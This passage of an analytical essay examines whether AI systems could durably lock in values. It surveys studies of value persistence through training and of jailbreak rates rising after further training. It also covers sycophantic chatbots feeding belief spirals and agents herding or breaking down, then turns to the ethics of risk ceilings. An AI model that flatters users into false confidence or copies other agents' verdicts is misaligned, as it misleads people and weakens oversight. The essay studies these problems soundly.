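Values can also survive much later training. Developers commonly train a model on example answers first and then on people's preferences between answers. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that the first stage largely set the values a model expressed on political topics, and that the second changed them very little when it used a standard set of preferences. For example, a small Llama model scored 0.38 for neutrality on immigration when trained on real chatbot conversations and 0.01 when trained on a different set of examples.

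*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that models kept most of their gains from safety training after further training to make them more helpful. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) found that training for helpfulness significantly weakened compassion for animals in one fairly small model, while training in computer programming preserved it. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the studies examined different values and taught them at different stages. A value may be most at risk from training that conflicts with it.

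*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to what an institution would do to preserve its values. Researchers gave models safety training and then trained them on 60,000 examples of unrelated educational material. Prompts designed to get round the safety training succeeded about 2% of the time before the additional training and 20% to 60% of the time afterwards, depending on the model. When the researchers mixed in 3,000 of the original safety examples, the rate stayed at about 2%. Reusing these examples also restored most of what the models had lost on tests of their broader values.

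This resembles the regular repair of stored data, but the researchers knew which behaviour to protect and had tests for it. An institution could lose values its founders never thought to test for.

### Preferences in different settings

An AI judge might keep the same weights forever and still decide differently depending on how a case is presented. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of options more than 1.2 million times. The models chose while writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script, or with no writing task.

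The models' broad ranking of 50 outcomes stayed much the same, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. After a change of that size, a model that had valued one life in the first region as much as two in the second could value it at only 0.8 of a life in the second, reversing its preference. In a separate test of preferences between countries, the most capable of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also the most sensitive to the task. Its choices differed significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons between settings, compared with 15 of 60 for the smallest model.

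An earlier study of 23 models by Mazeika and colleagues had made models' values look more stable. As Trhlik and colleagues describe it, the study found that larger models had more coherent preferences and that models from different developers tended to agree. But it varied only the wording of its questions, not the task, and a model's preferences can be coherent within each task and still differ between tasks.

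A judge like this might reliably uphold a ban on torture but give different answers about how many people a government may endanger to prevent a riot. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose briefing several copies differently, which would help reveal such disagreements but not settle them.

There is less evidence about whether preferences persist from one version of a model to the next. Trhlik and colleagues cite an audit in which GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini diverged by less than 3% in their judgments of places, but these are larger and smaller models of the same generation. An institution that replaced its systems every few years would need the same agreement across many generations to keep its values fixed.

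All these results are evidence against anyone being able to preserve a constitution for centuries with current methods. They are weaker evidence against the engineering case for lock-in, which assumes much better alignment and adds safeguards that these experiments did not test. The improvement between the two investment-fund studies slightly supports that case, though better resistance to emails falls far short of stable values.

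### How a loop of trust could fix a belief

People and AI systems also change each other, so drift inside a model is only part of the problem. A chatbot learns from what people write, people read its answers, and developers train later versions on what people write next. *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by Tianyi Qiu and co-authors, examines whether this loop could make a false belief permanent.

In the paper's model, everyone estimates the same unknown number. In each round, each person takes a new measurement with random error and adds it to a running average, which becomes more precise over time. An AI system collects everyone's current beliefs, combines them and reports the result. Each person then combines that report with their own average, giving more weight to whichever has the higher stated precision.

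Double counting makes people more confident without giving them new information. They treat the AI system's output as independent evidence, although it is partly based on what they told the system. The system then learns from beliefs that already reflect its earlier output, so each cycle counts the same evidence again.

A table of numbers called the trust matrix, W, describes how much each participant trusts each of the others. An entry of 0 means that one ignores another, 1 means that it accepts the other's claimed precision in full, and 0.1 means that it counts only a tenth of it. If q(t) lists everyone's confidence in round t, and p(t) lists the confidence that their own measurements justify, then

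q(t + 1) = p(t + 1) + W × q(t).

The result depends on the matrix's spectral radius, the largest of its eigenvalues ignoring minus signs. An eigenvalue is a factor by which the matrix scales certain patterns of numbers without otherwise changing them. In this model, the spectral radius is the long-run factor by which borrowed confidence grows or shrinks with each pass through the network.

If the spectral radius is below 1, borrowed confidence fades and everyone's belief converges on the truth with probability 1. If it is above 1, borrowed confidence grows exponentially while confidence from real measurements grows only linearly, so new measurements soon count for almost nothing. Under the theorem, at least one participant's belief then has zero probability of converging on the truth. When a single AI system advises many people, this is true of everyone's belief.

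For n people who talk only to one AI system, the spectral radius is √(n × a × b), where a is the AI system's trust in each person and b is each person's trust in the AI system. With 100 people, the spectral radius reaches the threshold when a and b are both 0.1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If both rise to 0.11, the product is 1.21, so confidence grows by 21% with each round trip between the people and the AI system. After 20 round trips, evidence from the first round has about 45 times its original weight, compared with less than 2% if a and b are both 0.09.

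This threshold looks low, but trust may fall as a group grows. According to the paper, a reader might learn less from a poll of five million people than from a conversation with five friends.

The theorem also doesn't imply that the permanent error is large. In the example with trust at 0.11, if each measurement is typically wrong by 10 units, the final belief will typically be wrong by less than 1, because it averages many people's early measurements. The published theorem uses the symbol for each person's private average, which would approach the truth in any case, but the proof is about the combined beliefs and shows that their error never disappears. A large permanent error would need something the model leaves out, such as a prejudice that most people share at the start.

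Permanence also depends on trust staying high. The paper extends the theorem to trust that changes slowly, but only if the spectral radius always stays above 1 by some margin. If the people in the example and the AI system both reduced their trust to 0.09 after 20 trips, the inflated weight of the early evidence would be gone after about 18 more trips. The lock-in would therefore last only as long as people kept overestimating their adviser's independence.

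### Simulated debates and real chat logs

To see whether the same thing happens with opinions in ordinary language, the team used the language model GPT-4.1 nano to simulate 100 people. Each had an opinion on one of four subjects from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline would be good for young people. Another copy of the model acted as an expert whose only information about the group's views came from the group itself. The simulated people consulted this expert and updated their opinions over up to 200 rounds.

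A separate model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four subjects, the group's opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9, whatever the initial mix. The prompts probably contributed to this, because in them the researchers described the expert as knowledgeable, told the simulated people not to call the issue complex and required them to take an "unambiguous stance".

Simulated people may also be poor substitutes for real ones. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) gave language models the profiles of human participants and the same comments the participants read, and the models did poorly at reproducing how the participants' opinions changed. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), an experiment on human participants, talking to a chatbot moved people's opinions only 0.12 points more than reading fixed statements did, a difference that could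 easily be chance. The chatbots moved much further towards the people's views. Other studies have found that language models can persuade people, so how much models influence people in the feedback loop probably depends on the subject and on how the model argues.

For evidence from outside the laboratory, the team used WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They extracted the concepts people mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Their main measure of diversity depends on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tend to be. It runs from 0, when all concepts are identical, to 1, when all are unrelated.

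The diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. The stronger evidence is that, on the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three dates the team could examine when new versions arrived. If people's interests were changing gradually for other reasons, the trend should not bend sharply on those dates. With other measures, one of the three results became ambiguous.

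The team also followed the heaviest users individually and controlled for language, conversation length and other differences. All six versions of this analysis linked new releases to lower diversity, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and say they don't yet know what caused the drops. They also can't tell from the data whether anyone's beliefs became false or harder to change, because people can talk about fewer subjects without believing fewer things.

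Changes in what people used the chatbot for could explain part of the pattern. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found that requests for information fell from 22.7% to 11.3% of WildChat use. A gradual shift like this wouldn't produce a sharp bend, but a new version that was better at certain tasks might immediately attract different uses.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* also names forces that work against the loop. People check facts, AI systems can gain abilities from sources other than human opinion, and users may find more varied uses for a chatbot as they get to know it. The paper leaves open how these forces interact with the loop.

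Later work suggests that developers could weaken the loop. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trained models to track where reports came from, then tested them in a simulation where people repeated an AI system's claims without adding evidence. The training reduced the resulting errors by an average of about 65% to 91%, depending on the model. This addresses double counting directly, but the simulation ran for only three rounds and included no real people.

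Beliefs can also become fixed without a shared loop. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a person who reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes that a flattering chatbot is impartial. That person can become confident of something false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains that when a chatbot picks examples to fit the user's theory, the user becomes more confident without getting any closer to the truth. Chatbots like these could leave millions of people with different fixed beliefs. That would make agreement harder, but it would not be a value lock-in unless everyone with power ended up within a narrow range of values.

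A government could also narrow the range of opinion deliberately. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) finds that when people talk to each other through a biased AI system, the bias can grow as their opinions spread. Whoever controlled that system could push a whole population's opinions in one direction without training the system on people's views.

### Years, institutions and deliberate preservation

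The systems in these experiments ran for a very short time compared with any regime. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives two examples of long tests: RE-Bench, which allows up to eight hours, and Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), capable models made a profit in most Vending-Bench runs, but every model had some runs with a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly related to how full the model's context was, so a larger memory might not prevent them.

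Short tests cannot easily rule out occasional breakdowns of this kind. In their main experiment, Menon and colleagues ran each model ten times for 30 steps. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong at each step would have had a 74% chance of completing all 300 steps without failing. At that rate, an enforcer that made a thousand decisions a day would go wrong about once a day.

An institution would also contain many AI systems, and copies can mislead each other. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) tested groups of identical models in which earlier models' choices shaped the recommendations shown to later models, and found that the models tended to follow the crowd. The paper also cites experiments in which mixed groups of people and AI systems kept more variety than groups of AI systems alone. If an institution's AI judges saw each other's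 verdicts before deciding, a unanimous panel might only be repeating the first opinion. Nobody has yet tested whether a whole institution of AI judges, supervisors and police would keep to its founding purpose while replacing its own members.

No one has made a sustained attempt to hold an AI system's values fixed with all the methods that the engineering case proposes. Such an attempt would have to continue through years of new learning and several generations of models, while a separate team tried to shift the system's values. Even if 100 independent systems all passed a ten-year test, we could only be reasonably confident that the chance of failure was below about 3 in 1,000 per year. The chance would have to be more than 4,000 times lower than that for a system to have an even chance of keeping its values for a million years.

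## How bad a lock-in is if it might end

Nobody yet knows whether an AI-enforced order would last a thousand years or a billion, but we can roughly estimate how much would be lost in each case and compare that with the loss from human extinction.

### Why writers class lock-in with extinction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Besides extinction, he lists three kinds of existential catastrophe that people could survive. In "permanent stagnation", humanity never reaches technological maturity, perhaps because a stable world regime blocks new technology. In "flawed realisation", humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally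 and irremediably flawed". In "subsequent ruination", it reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently.

"Dismally" means the future contains only a small part of the value it could have had, and "irremediably" means nobody could feasibly put it right. A tyranny has to meet both conditions to count as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's chart of risks lists an "ephemeral global tyranny" separately from the existential ones. He also says a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technology unused, would be an existential catastrophe "if not reversed".

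Ord calls a civilisation stuck in a terrible form, "with little or no value", an "unrecoverable dystopia". *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* quotes his remark that these states end, "as they eventually must", after which humanity is much more likely than before to collapse or die out instead of fulfilling its potential. A dystopia that ended after ten thousand years could therefore still count as unrecoverable, because the damage to humanity's prospects would outlast it.

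Greaves points out a difficulty with judging a takeover by how much value it eventually destroys. A dictatorship that looked permanent might collapse within a few years, so nobody living under it could be certain whether an existential catastrophe had happened. If the test is instead expected value, with the loss averaged over the possible lengths of the regime, the takeover can count as an existential catastrophe from its first day.

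### Loss by duration

Suppose that civilisation would otherwise last a billion years, all equally valuable, and that a lock-in makes the first million worthless but leaves the rest intact. The loss is 1,000,000 / 1,000,000,000, or 0.1% of the future's value. The table shows the loss for other durations and the number of people who would live under the regime if the population stayed at 8 billion and everyone lived for 80 years.

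| Length of lock-in | Share of a billion-year future | Share of a trillion-year future | Lives under the regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% | 100 billion |
| 1 million years | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 100 trillion |
| 100 million years | 10% | 0.01% | 10,000 trillion |
| 500 million years | 50% | 0.05% | 50,000 trillion |

If life under the regime were as bad as free life is good, each percentage would double.

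Counting all years equally probably exaggerates how bad it would be to lose the early ones. Bostrom expects a mature civilisation to start with one planet and perhaps some of its surroundings, and to take billions of years to reach even 1% of the resources it could eventually use. Most of the value would come late, so he calls a delay of several million years "brief". If energy limits the future more than time does, a lock-in that left the energy unused would only delay what came after it.

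The billion years is also an assumption, and is far too long if the risk of extinction stays high. If a free civilisation had a constant one-in-a-million chance of dying out each year, it would last a million years on average. A million-year lock-in with the same annual risk would destroy about 63% of the expected future, since that is the chance that humanity would die out before the regime ended. But if the regime prevented extinction while it lasted, the free civilisation that followed would still last a million years on average, so the lock-in would destroy almost none of the expected future.

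### What a temporary regime can take for good

The 0.1% figure depends heavily on the assumption that later years keep their full value. If a million-year regime made all later years 10% less valuable, the total loss would be just over 10%. The loss would be almost the same if the regime had lasted only a thousand years.

A lock-in that ends can still do lasting damage by using up resources that nobody can replace. A regime that used up 30% of the energy within civilisation's reach would eliminate about 30% of the future's potential, however soon it fell afterwards. On Earth, the regime might already have used the coal, oil and metals that are easiest to extract. Bostrom has suggested that survivors might then be unable to regain today's level of technology.

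A regime could also give away territory before it fell. Suppose star systems are as easy to defend as MacAskill thinks they might be, and that a world government sends loyal AI systems to settle 40% of those within reach, then collapses a century after taking power. People on Earth would be free, but if the settlements kept the government's values and produced nothing worthwhile, 40% of the future would be lost.

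Peoples and cultures can disappear too. MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes the crusade that Pope Innocent III began in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade lasted twenty years and killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 Catharism had vanished from Europe. The Church no longer has the power to wage such a crusade, but the Cathars have not come back. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticises Bostrom for leaving genocide out of his philosophy. It argues that people who commit genocide want to remove "some ways of being human" from the Earth permanently, which fits Bostrom's own definition of a lasting constraint on humanity's potential.

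If only the total value over a billion years matters, the loss of one culture makes almost no difference unless that culture would have changed what came later. This may be a reason to doubt that only the total matters.

Damage to the values of the people who were freed would be the hardest to detect. Suppose that before the regime humanity had a 50% chance of eventually choosing a good future, and that after centuries of education and genetic design under it the chance is only 30%. If a bad choice makes the future worthless, the regime has destroyed two-fifths of the future's expected value, even though nobody enforces its rules any more. The freed people might not see this as a loss, because they would judge the future by the values the regime had left them.

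### Whose losses count

For someone who adds up the value of all lives across the whole future, how bad a lock-in is depends almost entirely on how long it lasts, apart from any damage that remains after it ends. A thousand-year lock-in would cover about 100 billion lives, roughly as many people as have ever been born, but would take up only a millionth of a billion-year future.

Other moral views make the length of the future much less relevant. If only people now alive count, most of the durations in the table are equally bad. A 40-year-old who will live to 80 would spend the rest of her life under a regime that lasted forty years, and would be no worse off if it lasted a billion. Bostrom notes that this would change if medicine or mind uploading removed the limits on lifespan, because people alive at the time could then live into the far future, for as long as their resources held out.

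On another view, each generation has its own claim to live freely. A thousand-year lock-in would span about twelve full lifetimes, and the people who died before it ended would gain nothing from liberation in the year 1001. A longer lock-in would wrong more people, but the wrong to each of them would be no smaller if the future were longer. It would therefore be a mistake, on this view, to divide the harm by a billion years.

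A lock-in would change who met whom and when they had children, so within a few generations almost everyone born under it would be someone who would not otherwise have existed. If their lives were worth living, it is hard to argue that the lock-in made them worse off. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Someone who counts only harms that make a person worse off might therefore object to the lock-in mainly for what it did to people alive when it began, and to anyone whose life was not worth living. Many people would reply that denying a generation any say in how it lives wrongs its members, even if they would not otherwise have existed.

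The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes, sees the human future as a project that people share across generations, which includes the search for a fairer society, knowledge and better art. He thinks the project's continuity matters as well as total happiness. Extinction would end it, while a lock-in might just interrupt it if libraries and traditions survived. But after a thousand years of censorship, there might be nothing left to resume.

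*existential risk is badly named*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that many more moral theories give reason to worry about extinction and collapse than about stagnation and flawed realisation. Greaves describes people with the opposite priorities. Some doubt that extinction would be very bad, because they give much more weight to suffering than to happiness or because humans harm so many animals, but they would probably still regard a totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe. The post and Greaves can both be right, because flawed realisation is a broad category. It includes a state that tortures its citizens, which nearly every moral view condemns, and a contented civilisation that achieves a small fraction of what it could have, which is a catastrophe only to someone who cares a great deal about unrealised potential.

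### Better or worse than extinction

People who survive under a lock-in may have lives worth living, and they have some chance of escape, whereas extinction rules out both. But a regime could make people suffer for so long that extinction would have been better.

Both possibilities fit on one scale. Let a free future be worth 1 and extinction 0, and let a permanent lock-in be worth v, which is negative if it contains more bad than good. If the lock-in has probability p of being permanent and otherwise ends early without lasting damage, its expected value is

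p × v + (1 − p).

If p is 30%, the lock-in is worse than extinction only if v is below about −2.3, which means the permanent state would have to be more than twice as bad as a free future is good. If p is 90%, v only has to be below −0.11, and if p is 99%, a permanent state slightly worse than extinction is enough. 80,000 Hours writes that stable totalitarianism could be as bad as extinction or worse, but it is describing a case where people have "very little hope of recovery". A regime that was just as cruel but easier to escape would have a much better expected value.

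The threshold is easier to reach for someone who thinks suffering matters more than an equal amount of happiness. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives a personal estimate, from draft work, that it matters about four to ten times as much. With a weight of ten, and p still at 30%, the lock-in would be worse than extinction if its misery were about a quarter as intense as the happiness of the free future.

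There may also be no limit to how bad a permanent state could be. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) imagine a future that uses all the solar system's resources to keep a vast number of beings in excruciating pain. Making this future ten times larger seems to make it about ten times worse, but making a wonderful society ten times larger doesn't obviously make it ten times better. Suppose one solar system of happy people comes close to the greatest possible good. About 10²² star systems are within reach, so the worst future would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Anyone who gave the worst future even a one-in-10²² chance would then have to conclude that humanity's survival was bad on average. MacAskill and Assadi offer this as a reason to doubt that the limit on goodness is so low.

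One reader replied that future people could end lives that were not worth living, so there would be few such lives unless somebody deliberately created suffering as a threat. This is a fair point about free societies, but it gives little reassurance about a regime that could prevent its subjects from dying.

### Nearly best or nearly worthless

So far, v could take any value, but some writers doubt that intermediate values matter much. Bostrom's rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He has written that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

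MacAskill and Assadi call a strict version of this idea "Dichotomy". It holds that nearly all the probability lies close to either zero value or some very high value, and that nothing anyone does can move the future out of those two clusters. If Dichotomy is true, a permanent lock-in is either almost harmless or about as bad as extinction. They consider three arguments for Dichotomy.

The first argument is that societies converge, so any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value might go on improving until it reached 90%. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what was good and not care, or might avoid hearing arguments that could change his mind.

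There might also be a limit to how good a future can be, low enough that any decent society would come close to it. But harm seems to have no such limit, so bad futures could still differ enormously in how bad they are.

The remaining argument is that the best use of resources might produce a thousand times more value than nearly any other likely use, which would make every future that missed it almost worthless by comparison. The evidence is mixed. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Yet most people in MacAskill and Assadi's informal polls would not take a 50% risk of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about the claim, and argue that even if true it would not establish Dichotomy, because if groups that pursued the best use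 held 30% of the star systems, the future would have about 30% of its possible value.

This last reply is persuasive, because a division of territory could produce almost any intermediate result. It also means that a lock-in can do great damage without being a catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. MacAskill and Assadi separate the two effects an action can have. If P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, and the subscripts b and x stand for doing nothing and for taking the action, then the change in expected value is

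(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

In their example, governments could form a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make the future 5% less valuable at all times. If the future without that government is worth 100, the first term is a gain of 1 and the second is a loss of 5. Under Maxipok, governments should form it, even though this makes the future worse by 4.

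The result depends on the loss being permanent. If the world government fell after a fifth of the future had passed and left no lasting damage, the loss would be only 1, which equals the gain. In a billion-year future, the government could rule for up to 200 million years and still be worth having, provided that the risk it removed did not return. On these figures, a mild lock-in that never ends loses fifty times as much value as a million years in which nothing of value happens.

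MacAskill and Assadi posted a shorter version, *Against Maxipok*, on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, and several readers objected. One said that a rule of thumb cannot be false, and that MacAskill and Assadi had attacked a stronger form of Dichotomy than its supporters need. In that reader's weaker version, most lock-ins that steer humanity away from the best outcomes leave the future with less than 10% of the value it could have had, so they count as existential catastrophes. This version is harder to refute because it allows for exceptions, but it is little more than an intuition about which values people are likely to lock in.

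Another reader suggested that if a vast number of groups divided up space, their good and bad choices would average out. Most futures would then have a similar total value, and the main task would be to avoid extinction before the division. This holds only if the groups choose more or less independently. A world government that gave every territory to its own supporters, for example, would shift the average.

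A more practical objection was that rival powers such as the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values or procedures to make permanent. This is a good reason to prioritize preventing extinction where cooperation is scarce, but it does not make a permanent 5% loss any smaller.

The loss from a lock-in also depends on what would probably have happened without it. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill expects that humanity will probably survive this century, but that the future will then have, on average, less than 10% of the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve. If so, extinction would destroy, on average, less than a tenth of what was possible. A permanent lock-in worth 12% would be better than leaving the future open, though nobody could know this at the time.

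### A worked discount

Suppose that someone has 30% credence that a particular lock-in would be permanent, and thinks that a permanent one would destroy 80% of the future's expected value. Extinction would destroy all of it. Ignoring any harm from a lock-in that ends, the expected loss is

0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24,

or 24% of the loss from extinction. On these figures, removing a 1% chance of the lock-in would be worth about as much as removing a 0.24% chance of extinction.

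A temporary lock-in adds little to the expected loss if the damage ends with the regime. A 70% chance of losing a million years out of a billion adds 0.07 percentage points. If the regime also makes all later years 10% less valuable, the temporary case adds about 7 points and the total rises to 31%.

All these inputs are guesses. The 30% credence in permanence is not taken from a published estimate, because those mostly concern different events or much shorter periods. The 80% loss is partly a prediction about which values would win and partly a moral judgment about how bad they would be. Credences from 5% to 60% and losses from 50% to 100% give expected losses from 2.5% to 60%. If the permanent state were as bad as a free future would be good, the loss would be 200%, and even a 30% credence would give an expected loss of 60%.

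The figure for extinction is also a guess. If MacAskill is right to reduce the loss from extinction by 75% to account for replacement civilisations, and a locked-in regime would keep any replacement out, extinction would remove 25% of the value at stake and the lock-in 24%, so they would be almost equally bad.

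## How much risk of lock-in may be imposed on others

A company that builds advanced AI exposes billions of people to risks they did not choose. Suppose it may expose them to at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, a figure similar to those safety regulators use. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as roughly the most that an industry may impose on a member of the public. If lock-in would be less bad than extinction, the company may presumably impose a somewhat larger chance of it.

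### Converting one ceiling into another

If only expected loss matters, the ceiling for lock-in is the ceiling for extinction divided by how bad a lock-in is relative to extinction. On the earlier estimate that a lock-in counts for 24% as much, the ceiling is

(1 / 10,000) / 0.24 ≈ 1 / 2,400.

The table shows how this changes with confidence that the lock-in would be permanent. As before, a permanent lock-in destroys 80% of the future's value.

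| Credence in permanence | Ceiling if a lock-in that ends leaves no damage | Ceiling if it makes all later years 10% less valuable |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 60% | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 5,200 |
| 30% | 1 in 2,400 | 1 in 3,100 |
| 10% | 1 in 800 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 1% | 1 in 80 | 1 in 1,100 |

Lowering the credence that lock-in would be permanent from 100% to 30% raises the ceiling on risk by a factor of just over three. To raise it a hundredfold, a developer would have to be 99% sure that the lock-in would end, and neither the engineering arguments nor the historical record supports that much confidence. The developer would also have to be sure that the regime would leave almost no lasting damage. If it made later years 10% less valuable, the ceiling could not rise above 1 in 1,000, however sure the developer was that the lock-in would end.

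The ceiling can also be lower than the one for extinction. If a permanent lock-in would be as bad as a free future would be good, and the developer is 90% sure any lock-in would be permanent, the ceiling is 1 in 18,000.

A developer can't use both ceilings in full, because the two risks add up. A developer that imposes a 1 in 20,000 chance of extinction has used half its allowance and may impose only a 1 in 4,800 chance of lock-in. Several developers can together exceed the limit even if each stays within it. 80,000 Hours estimates the chance of stable totalitarianism at about 0.3% over a century, which is more than seven times the 1 in 2,400 ceiling. That estimate covers every government and group, but a single company responsible for an eighth of the risk would be close to its limit.

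### Trading survival for growth

Economists have asked how much risk humanity as a whole should accept in return for AI's benefits, and some of their answers are far above 1 in 10,000. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who decides how long to run an AI system that makes people richer by a fraction g each year but has a chance δ each year of killing everyone. The planner should continue for as long as

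v ≤ g / δ,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 in the United States today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes around $40,000 a year. Suppose that AI raises consumption by 10% a year. If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, and the planner should switch the system off immediately. If δ is 1%, g/δ is 10, and the planner should run it until people are so rich that v reaches 10.

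How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, v rises slowly. The planner then runs the system for 40 years, consumption grows 55-fold, and humanity accepts a one in three chance of extinction. Economists often assume that well-being approaches an upper limit as people get richer. In Jones's main example with such a limit, the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk of extinction has reached 4%.

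Jones also considers a risk that humanity takes only once, when it adopts the technology. With the same limit on well-being, 10% growth justifies a risk of up to 4.9%. Unlimited consumption overnight would justify only 7.1%, because nobody's well-being could go past the limit. If AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived 200 years on average instead of 100, 10% growth would justify a 29% risk. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, so they can outweigh a large chance of early death.

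These results change as the planner gives later generations more weight. The acceptable risk then falls towards zero if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but it can exceed 90% if AI does lengthen them, because all those generations would live longer too. Delay can also be worthwhile if it makes AI safer. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model to include pauses, and in the version corrected in August 2025, pausing is best in some cases.

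Jones sets the value of being dead at zero, so his formula needs one more term if the bad outcome is a lock-in. Let A be the value of a world where AI goes well, N the value of a world without it, and L the value of life under the lock-in. The highest acceptable risk is

(A − N) / (A − L).

Where Jones finds a limit of 4.9%, A is only about 5% greater than N. If life under the regime would be half as good as life without AI, the limit rises to about 9%. If it would be as bad as life without AI is good, the limit falls to 2.5%. Living longer would then not be a benefit, because it would prolong the misery.

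Jones's planner would also care little whether the lock-in was permanent or ended after 200 years. In Jones's main case, each year counts about 2% less than the year before, so the first 200 years carry 98% of the total weight.

### Life expectancy and the best time to launch

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people now alive, and finds that they should often accept even greater risks. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises average life expectancy when

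(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97%. At a 96% risk, everyone would very probably die, but the average would still rise to 56 years. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the same reasoning would give a limit of 33%.

Developers can also wait while AI becomes safer. If safety work reduces the risk at a rate r, and people's yearly chance of death is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it, Bostrom's formula implies that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

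(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

With his life expectancies, this is about 19% if safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, and about 3% if it halves the risk each year. Waiting for the risk to fall to 1 in 10,000 would be worthwhile only if safety work halved the risk roughly once a day.

People would also disagree about when to launch. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, someone with eight years left to live should want to launch at a 54% risk, while someone with sixty years left should wait until it falls to 13%. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a policy giving priority to the worst off would therefore delay it less.

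In more detailed versions of the model, safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system. The best strategy in these versions is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. Bostrom says his results don't imply any particular policy. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he adds that the best date overall depends on factors he left out, and that he had originally planned to analyse existential risk as well.

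Longer lives could make a failed launch much worse if it led to lock-in instead of extinction. If people lived an average of 1,400 years under the regime, and each year was as bad as an ordinary year is good, the 97% limit would fall to 49%. But if the regime fell after a century, about 93% of them would still be alive, with another 1,400 years ahead on average. Eventual escape would therefore matter far more to them than to people with ordinary lifespans.

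### What each person could object to

Jones and Bostrom both allow large gains for some people to outweigh losses to others. Contractualists, such as the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, reject adding up gains and losses across people in this way. They ask whether any individual could reasonably object to a principle that permits an act, and they compare objections one at a time. On this view, a million people's headaches can't outweigh one person's death.

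Risk makes this test harder to apply, because most people exposed to a risk are never harmed by it. In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a permanent limp. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete recovery and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Frick judges the choice by each child's prospects beforehand (*ex ante*). Every child has better prospects with the second vaccine, so he thinks doctors may use it, even though about 1,000 children will die.

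Sophia Reibetanz argued in 1998 that if we know somebody will suffer a harm, we should give that person's objection its full weight even if we can't yet say who they are. If we judge by the outcome (*ex post*), a child who dies has a much stronger objection than one left with a limp, so doctors should use the first vaccine. Critics of the *ex ante* view also point out that this view makes the answer depend on what the doctors know. If they had a list of the 1,000 children who would die, each of those children would have a decisive objection to the second vaccine, even though the number of deaths would be the same.

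Frick restricts his view by requiring each step of a policy to be justifiable when someone carries it out. A policy might improve everyone's prospects by choosing a few people at random for lethal medical experiments, but the people chosen could still object when the experiments began. A founder who planned to persecute dissenters after taking power would fail this test, however good everyone's prospects had looked beforehand. It is less clear whether a developer who only made that persecution possible would fail it too.

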